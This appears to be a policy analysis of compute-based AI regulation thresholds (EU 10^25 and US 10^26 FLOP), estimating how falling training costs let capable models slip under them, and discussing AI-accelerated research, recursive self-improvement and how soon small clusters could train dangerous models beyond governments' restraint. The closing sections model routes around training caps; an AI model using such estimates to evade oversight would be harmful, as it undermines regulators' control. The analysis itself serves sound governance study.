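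The 10^26 threshold has stayed in use even though the 2023 US executive order that introduced it was revoked. California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all use 10^26 operations as their starting threshold. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and its enforcement decree also uses 10^26 FLOP as the starting point for safety duties. When Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, the threshold was almost two years old, and training methods had improved a great deal. The federal FRONTIER Act, which was still in committee in September 2026, would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them.

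### How many models each threshold catches

In mid-2025, Epoch AI searched new releases, benchmark leaderboards and popular downloads, and found 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It could not rule out another 22. About 4 of the 33 were announced in 2023, 17 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025.

| Date | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023, counted | 4 | None |
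| End of 2024, counted | 21 | None |
| Mid-2025, counted | 33, and up to 22 more | 2, one of them speculative |
| Start of 2026, forecast | No forecast | About 10 |
| Start of 2027, forecast | No forecast | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| End of 2028, forecast | 165 | 81 |
| Start of 2030, forecast | No forecast | 235 (61 to 528) |

The 2028 forecasts come from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. The others are from the median scenario Epoch AI published in May 2025, with its conservative and aggressive scenarios in brackets.

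Nobody appears to have published a count for either threshold since mid-2025, so the forecasts are hard to check. For 10^25, the 2025 pace of about 24 new models a year would bring the total to about 117 by the end of 2028. Reaching 165 would require the pace to keep rising.

By the start of 2026, the public record included two to four models above 10^26 FLOP, well short of the roughly ten that Epoch AI had forecast. Grok 3 took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and Grok 4 a speculative 5.0 × 10^26. Claude Opus 4 has a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26, but the plausible range starts at 5 × 10^25. Epoch AI's 2025 list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, a figure inferred from benchmark scores, while the online estimate used earlier to compare it with GPT-5 was 3 to 6 × 10^26. The higher figure fits better with Epoch AI's later conclusion that GPT-4.5 took more compute than GPT-5.

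Some of the shortfall may be real. The forecast assumed that the largest training run would keep growing 4.6-fold a year, reaching about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, but Epoch AI still lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known. But developers also disclose less than they used to. Epoch AI has no compute figure for OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, for Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8, or for Gemini 3.1 Pro, any of which could be above 10^26.

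Whether the European threshold catches too many models depends on the standard of capability. Of the 33 models above it, 20 have ECI scores, and only one of those, Mistral Large, scored clearly below the original GPT-4 (121.0 against 126.2). The threshold therefore covered models of GPT-4's class with few false alarms. It looks worse by 2025 standards, because eleven of the 20 score below OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with an eighteenth of the threshold's compute. The AI Act presumes that models like those eleven pose systemic risk, but not that gpt-oss-20b does.

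The count of 33 is uncertain, because Epoch AI grades only nine of the estimates as high-precision. For many closed models, it inferred compute from benchmark scores, using the relationship between the two among models whose compute is known. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the typical error was a factor of 2.2. The method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen2.5-72B, which is above the European threshold of 10^25, but the true figure is about 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. These estimates also assume the relationship between score and compute that a test of the thresholds has to check, so the comparisons below rely on them as little as possible.

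### Models below 10^25 FLOP that beat GPT-4

In September 2024, Qwen2.5-72B became the first model with a published compute estimate below the European threshold to outscore the original GPT-4. The table lists it and later examples, with scores from Epoch AI. "Confident" and "likely" are Epoch AI's grades for its compute estimates.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI (GPT-4 = 126.2) | Reliability of the compute estimate |
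|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 129.1 | Calculated from published size and data |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142.0 | Confident |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 144.8 | Likely |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.7 | Confident |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 136.8 | Epoch AI estimate |
| GLM-4.6 | September 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 141.3 | Likely |
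| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.1 | Likely |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 | Likely |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 143.9 | Likely |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 | Likely |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 149.2 | Likely |

GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points, so the date of the first match is also uncertain. DeepSeek-V2 came within 1.6 points of GPT-4 in May 2024 with about 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of GPT-4's compute. Meta's Llama 3 70B, trained with about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, had already passed the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 121.9, in April 2024.

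The table probably understates what the threshold misses, because few closed models have compute estimates and every model in the table has open weights. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, were likely below 10^25 FLOP given their size. When o1-mini came out in September 2024, it had the highest ECI score of any model. If Epoch AI is right, the leading model on that index was below the European threshold less than a year after lawmakers agreed on the number, and before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

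The thresholds look better in 2026 to a regulator who cares more about the current leaders than about GPT-4's abilities. In July 2025 the best model in the table trailed the leader, o3-pro, by 3 points. In April 2026 DeepSeek-V4-Pro trailed GPT-5.5 Pro by 12 points, which is almost 11 months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures. Missing compute estimates may explain part of that widening. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 152.0 in June but has no compute figure. DeepSeek's V4 Flash scored 154.4 at the end of July, 8 points behind the record. If it took less compute than V4-Pro, as its place in DeepSeek's range suggests, the gap had shrunk again to about seven months.

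### The American threshold and the leading models

Based on public estimates, no level of capability is known to have appeared first in a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Grok 3 scored 139.1, below the 142.7 that o1 had reached two months earlier with a speculative 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.5, which may have exceeded the threshold, also trailed the leading models at the time. Grok 4 scored 146.9, slightly below the 147.1 of OpenAI's o3, whose training compute is not publicly known. GPT-5 then took the lead with an estimated two-thirds of the threshold.

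In 2025, the US threshold of 10^26 mostly identified models trained with a lot of compute, which were not the most capable ones. Transformer reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model without gaining a marked advantage over GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and that some observers blame weaker methods. The leading models of 2026 may well have crossed 10^26. Their developers know whether they have, and California's SB 53 has required them to act on that information since it took effect in January 2026.

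The 10^26 threshold also has no reference model from 2023, since nobody had trained one that large. A tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 on the Rosetta Stone scale. Five models from GPT-4 to GPT-5 have scores on both that scale and ECI, and the two sets of scores line up almost exactly, with 0.39 corresponding to about 9 ECI points. A 10^26 FLOP run with GPT-4's methods would therefore have scored roughly 132 on ECI.

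DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024, and its pre-training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. By this estimate, the first capability the executive order was written to catch was available for a thirtieth of the compute before the order was revoked, which also put it below the European threshold. A 33-fold saving in 21 months is about 7-fold a year. The slope comes from Meta's models, and a steeper or flatter one would change the result, but the only speculative estimate for a closed model in the calculation is GPT-4's.

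### What the formula predicted

The coverage-window formula gives the compute that 2023's capabilities should need by December 2026, three and three-quarter years after GPT-4.

| Fall per year (*a*) | To match GPT-4 | To match a 10^26 FLOP run with GPT-4's methods | Capabilities first reached at 10^26 FLOP that have slipped below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP | Those from before November 2024 |
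| 10 | 3.7 × 10^21 FLOP | 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP | Those from before December 2025 |
| 20 | 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP | Those from before March 2026 |

At any of these rates, it became possible long ago to train a model with GPT-4's capabilities using less compute than the European threshold. The American threshold was always too high to cover GPT-4, but a model can now match a 10^26 FLOP run with GPT-4's methods while staying below it. The smallest figures are hard to believe, though. A single A100 chip at its full rated speed performs 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP in about ten days, and Microsoft used more than that to train phi-1, which could only write short Python functions. A rate of 20 can't have held for GPT-4's capabilities over the whole period. Even at a rate of 10, one A100 could train a GPT-4 equivalent in under five months, and nobody has shown anything close to that. Such implausible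 figures would be expected if efficiency gains are smaller at small compute budgets.

The compute needed to match a given model has been falling by more than a factor of 3 a year. At a factor of 3, matching GPT-4 in August 2025 should have taken about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, but gpt-oss-20b beat GPT-4 by 10 points with about a third of that. Comparing the two models' compute gives a fall of at least a factor of 4.6 a year, or 3.4 if GPT-4 took only half the estimated compute. Distillation may explain part of that saving.

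The timing of the crossings is a more direct test for the European threshold. Three models led the ECI on release and have compute estimates that Epoch AI didn't infer from benchmark scores. For each one, the table compares how long training an equally capable model continued to require more than 10^25 FLOP with the formula's prediction.

| First model | Estimated compute | First comparable model below 10^25 | Observed window | At *a* = 3 | At *a* = 10 | At *a* = 20 |
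|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Qwen2.5-72B | 18 months | 8 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| o1, December 2024 | 4 × 10^25 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 7 months | 15 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, within a point | 9 months | 21 months | 10 months | 8 months |

GPT-4's window lasted longer than any of the three rates predicts. By the formula alone, less than 10^25 FLOP would have been enough to match GPT-4's capability before negotiators in Brussels finished their work. But the formula only estimates when that much compute becomes enough, and a developer still has to do the training. In 2023, few companies outside the leading laboratories had the chips or the know-how for a run of nearly 10^25 FLOP, and OpenAI had published almost nothing about how it made GPT-4. Training efficiency may also have improved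 more slowly before 2024.

The two later windows fit a rate of about 10 best, a rate of 20 nearly as well, and a rate of 3 much worse. These fits depend heavily on speculative compute estimates for OpenAI's models. If o1 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, its window implies a rate of only about 3, and if it took 8 × 10^25, the rate is about 32. The windows may also be shorter than measured, which would mean a higher rate. The Qwen3 model took less than half the threshold, so the compute needed had probably fallen below 10^25 FLOP some time before its release. And if o4-mini was below the threshold, as Epoch AI suspects, o1's window was only four months.

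The estimate of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V4-Pro also fills in the figure missing from CAISI's comparison of that model with GPT-5. It is close to the 9 × 10^24 FLOP that the formula gave for a rate of 20.

No single rate fits the whole record. The compute needed to match a leading model has probably fallen about 10-fold a year since late 2024, and a rate of 3-fold a year seems to fit neither that period nor the total fall since GPT-4. At the 10-fold rate, the European threshold covers a new capability from a model like GPT-5 for less than a year.

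### The power to change the European number

The AI Act gives the Commission two ways to respond, and it appears to have used neither by late 2026. One is to change the threshold itself. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a worldwide system for halting large training runs, notes that the Commission can do this through delegated acts, without a new law. It suggests revising a threshold whenever a model reaches a set level of performance with less compute than the previous best. Under that rule, the Commission would have had reason to act several times since 2024, beginning with DeepSeek-V2 or Qwen2.5-72B.

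Lowering the threshold enough to restore coverage of GPT-4's abilities would also cover many models that nobody considers dangerous. The threshold would have to fall below 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP to include gpt-oss-20b. Epoch AI counted at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23 in 2025, though a threshold of 5 × 10^23 would catch fewer. A threshold of 5 × 10^24 would cover fewer models still, but of the eleven models in the table it would add only Qwen2.5-72B, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

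The Commission can also designate individual models. A developer that expects to reach 10^25 FLOP has two weeks to notify the Commission, but according to Digital Magazin, a German trade publication, the Commission can still designate a model at 9 × 10^24 based on benchmark results, user numbers or expert warnings. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated compute is 3% below the threshold. That gap is far smaller than the error in the estimate, and counting post-training in full could put the model above the threshold. DeepSeek's own records would show whether the model reached it. If it didn't, designation would bring it under the rules without adding hundreds of weaker models.

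The Commission's guidelines also use a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model counts as general-purpose, which brings basic duties such as technical documentation. If the compute needed to match GPT-4 falls tenfold a year, it would have dropped below this threshold in mid-2025. If it falls threefold a year, it will do so in early 2028. No model with a published compute estimate has yet matched GPT-4 using less than 10^23 FLOP, but gpt-oss-20b is within a factor of six of that figure.

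## What could speed up or slow down the decay

The measured rates come from a period when training budgets grew several-fold a year and people did most of the research. Neither condition is certain to last, so a regulator who sets a threshold in 2026 has to guess how the pace of progress will change.

Changing the pace of research by some factor multiplies the logarithm of the catch-up rate by the same factor. If researchers make a year's progress in six months, a 10-fold yearly fall in the compute needed becomes 100-fold, because two tenfold falls fit into one year. Every coverage window then halves. The table shows the resulting windows, in months, for a capability that first appears at 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

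| Threshold | Old rate (*a*) | Pace unchanged | Pace doubles at once | Pace doubles gradually every year | Pace halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 3 | 18 | 9 | 12 | 35 |
| 10^26 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 17 |
| 10^25 | 3 | 43 | 21 | 22 | 85 |
| 10^25 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 13 | 41 |

Gradual acceleration shortens long windows the most. A 43-month window shrinks by half, while an 8-month window loses only a month or two.

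### AI systems doing AI research

If the decay speeds up, the most likely cause is AI itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of research tasks its agents complete on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing code for the software that serves models to users, and OpenAI says people remain central.

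Anthropic has a formal threshold for this kind of speed-up, which it describes as "dramatic" acceleration due to AI. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, to meet it, the company has to see or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI has to be a plausible cause. In July 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold and was not close to replacing its researchers. By November, Anthropic said in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has.

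Cotra's view rests on an investigation by METR, where she works, though she did not take part in it. METR staff reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR put capability progress at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert that to a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI alone.

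Doubling the rate of capability growth is a bigger change than doubling the rate at which methods improve, because capability also grows with training compute. In the formula *a* = e^(g / k) / G, with the earlier values for capability growth (g = 0.55), the gain from compute (k = 0.168) and compute growth (G = 4), the compute needed falls 6.6-fold a year. Doubling g alone makes it fall about 174-fold a year, which would shorten windows by a factor of 2.7. A 174-fold fall is hard to believe as a catch-up rate. Some of the extra capability may come from post-training compute that G leaves out, and the estimate describes one leading company, whose new methods may take months to reach anyone else. Followers could still speed up without learning those methods, since they can buy or download capable coding agents.

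Whether the acceleration continues depends on a feedback loop, in which better models make research more productive and the research makes better models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this loop would keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute. The condition is that three quantities multiply to more than 1:

(growth of efficiency / growth of research effort) × (research effort gained per ECI point) × (ECI points gained per unit of efficiency) > 1

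A unit of efficiency here is a 2.7-fold saving in compute, one step on the natural logarithm scale. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so they put the first quantity at 1. They put the third at 6.5. For the loop to sustain itself, each ECI point therefore has to add at least 1 / 6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. They estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported working 4 times as fast with AI. That gain came over 16 ECI points, or about 9% per point. This is below 15%, and they think the survey figure is too high, so they conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, though it was getting stronger.

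The 15% requirement is sensitive to its inputs. If efficiency grows 10-fold a year, as Ho guesses, and research effort still triples, the requirement falls to about 7%, which the 9% already exceeds. But the 6.5 comes from a fit across all models, which attributes to compute the effects of everything that improved alongside it. The slope within Meta's model families gives about 3.9. Using that figure with 10-fold efficiency growth puts the requirement at about 12%, so the evidence doesn't show whether 9% is enough.

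Evidence on diminishing returns also conflicts. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents working on the NanoGPT speedrun found cheap improvements at first but stalled after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would stop further acceleration. METR's finding is more relevant because the speedrun is a small problem that people had already worked on extensively, but Anthropic withheld much of the evidence behind the finding.

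In August 2025, METR asked experts and skilled forecasters whether the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029. The experts' median probability was 20%, and the forecasters' was 8%. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho gives about a 15% chance that efficiency would improve 100,000-fold in a year if AI took over AI research. At that speed, a capability that first appeared at 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need less than 10^25 after a little over four months. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI systems that outperform the best human research teams to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

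### Limits on compute

A shortage of chips or electricity, or a legal cap on training, could slow improvements in training methods. The size of the slowdown depends on whether compute matters more for discovering a method or for benefiting from it.

Peter Barnett's 2025 study, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used in the experiments that introduced each one. Nine of them took negligible compute, often because they did the same mathematics faster and needed no full training run. About half could have been developed under a cap of either GPT-2's training compute or eight Nvidia H100 chips.

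The published experiments leave out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale, so the real research took more compute. But researchers under a cap would also have used less, so on that count the study overstates the effect of a cap. The compute used in experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year, and on that trend the typical innovation in 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level would restrict research more than the historical count suggests.

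Scaling experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, suggest that the most valuable methods save more compute in larger training runs. If so, much of what looks like steady invention comes from a few old ideas saving more compute as training runs grow. Those savings would stop growing if training runs stopped growing, so they conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

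The Transformer shows how both findings can be true. Barnett estimates that its inventors used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single eight-chip machine, so a strict cap would have allowed the discovery. Most of its value came later, in training runs thousands of times larger. Scale can also matter for recognising a good idea. Josephson argues that some methods look useless or harmful in small tests, although he accepts that experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s are often enough to spot the promising ones.

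This distinction limits how much a compute shortage would slow a threshold's loss of coverage. If the largest training runs stopped growing at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, leading models would improve more slowly. But a follower trying to match an existing capability with 10^25 FLOP already has methods that work well at that size, so the catch-up rate would fall less than the frontier rate. Ho notes that capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is some evidence that progress doesn't depend on growing runs. He thinks better data explains the improvement more easily than scale does.

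A cap could even bring dangerous capabilities below a fixed threshold sooner, by encouraging more research on small training runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because large runs were available, and that they would look for methods suited to small ones if compute were scarce. Barnett's study raises the same possibility.

### Secrecy and access to leading models

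When leading companies stop publishing their methods, those methods reach followers later. All 36 innovations in Barnett's study came from published work, and 12 of the 17 he catalogued for DeepSeek-V3 originated outside DeepSeek.

Anthropic has itself made this argument for secrecy. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company cut a lot from METR's report because it might give "a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also gave commercial sensitivity as a reason. Nobody has measured how long such withholding delays other developers.

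If secrecy delays every method by the same period, it adds that period to the window and leaves the rate unchanged:

coverage window = ln(F0 / T) / ln *a* + delay

A six-month delay from secrecy lengthens a 43-month window by about 14% and an 8-month window by 75%, so secrecy matters most when methods improve fast. Keeping a model private has a similar effect because followers can't distill from it. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories would be about twice as far behind if they couldn't follow American work, which gives a rough idea of the combined effect.

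Holding back a finished model also lengthens the window, but published data may not show this because analysts usually date a capability from its public release. If a company used the model internally for six months before release, a follower who matches it six months after release would be recorded as six months behind, when the actual gap is a year.

Secrecy does not slow the company that holds the secret. That company can use its best methods to train a small, cheap model below the threshold, as OpenAI probably did with o1-mini. Secrecy therefore limits the capability to fewer developers, who already report to regulators because of their larger models, but models with that capability may still fall below the threshold. Secrecy also stops limiting who has the capability once someone steals or publishes a capable model's parameters. Barnett notes that the parameters of the leading open models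 take up only about a terabyte, and that a model trained on tens of thousands of chips can run on a few.

### Whether there is a floor

The compute needed for a capability can't fall forever, because a model has to be large enough to store what it knows and has to learn it from some amount of text. But nobody has established the minimum for any capability that would worry a regulator.

Particular techniques have visible limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level chip code that already runs at 50% of the maximum possible speed, so its speed can at most double. They also show how one component can limit the overall gain. If training consists of two necessary steps and researchers improve only one, total compute can't fall below what the other step uses. If that other step initially takes a fifth of the compute, efficiency can improve at most fivefold until someone improves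 that step too.

Gains from better data may plateau similarly. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pre-training text gives a one-off gain, whereas developers can keep producing new exercises for post-training, perhaps with AI's help. So far there is no sign of a plateau, even for an old capability. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's level of text prediction 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.6-fold a year.

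A minimum amount of compute for training a generally capable model would do little to help existing laws. Suppose, as an invented example, that such a model needs at least a billion active parameters and a trillion tokens of text. Training it would take about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the European threshold. A minimum that low would matter only to someone worried about very small clusters.

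### Testing *The Closing Window*

In a 2026 paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett lists continued algorithmic progress as one cause, alongside chip smuggling and political obstacles. He rates this progress as almost impossible to reverse. The estimates he cites for its pace range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

The half-life formula gives the time until a small cluster can train a dangerous model. The table assumes that a dangerous capability first appears at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and that someone is willing to train for a year at the chips' full rated speed.

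| Hardware | FLOP in a year | Years at *a* = 3 | At *a* = 10 | At *a* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 3.2 × 10^24 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 8 H100s | 2.5 × 10^23 | 6.9 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| One A100 | 9.8 × 10^21 | 9.9 | 4.7 | 2.6 |

Training could start on these dates, and the model would arrive a year later. Running at 40% of rated speed adds about 10 months at *a* = 3 and 5 months at *a* = 10. The first row also covers a group that links a dozen clusters of eight chips, if such distributed training becomes practical. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters to prevent that.

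His argument that governments would have to keep lowering a cap on training holds at every rate in his range. A cap set at a tenth of the compute a dangerous model needs lasts 2.1 years at *a* = 3 and 7 months at *a* = 60. He says that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably also require restrictions on research. That is right for a cap with a thin margin at the fast rates, but at *a* = 3 a cap with a hundredfold margin would last about four years without those restrictions.

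The warning about small clusters is much less certain, because it extends rates measured on large models to smaller compute budgets, where progress has been slower. If the compute needed falls 10-fold a year until it reaches 10^24 FLOP, then 2-fold a year, close to the rates measured in small training runs, eight H100s would be enough after 4.7 years instead of 3.3, and one A100 after 9.4 years instead of 4.7. Faster research with AI would bring those dates forward, especially since agents can run small experiments with little compute.

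Barnett's proposed regime would slow the decline. The published rates include followers who copied or distilled an existing model, and under a successful ban no dangerous model would exist to learn from. Restrictions on research would slow the decline further. Neither effect applies until the regime begins. At *a* = 10, the number of chips needed for a given capability falls tenfold with each year of delay, leaving governments many more clusters to find.
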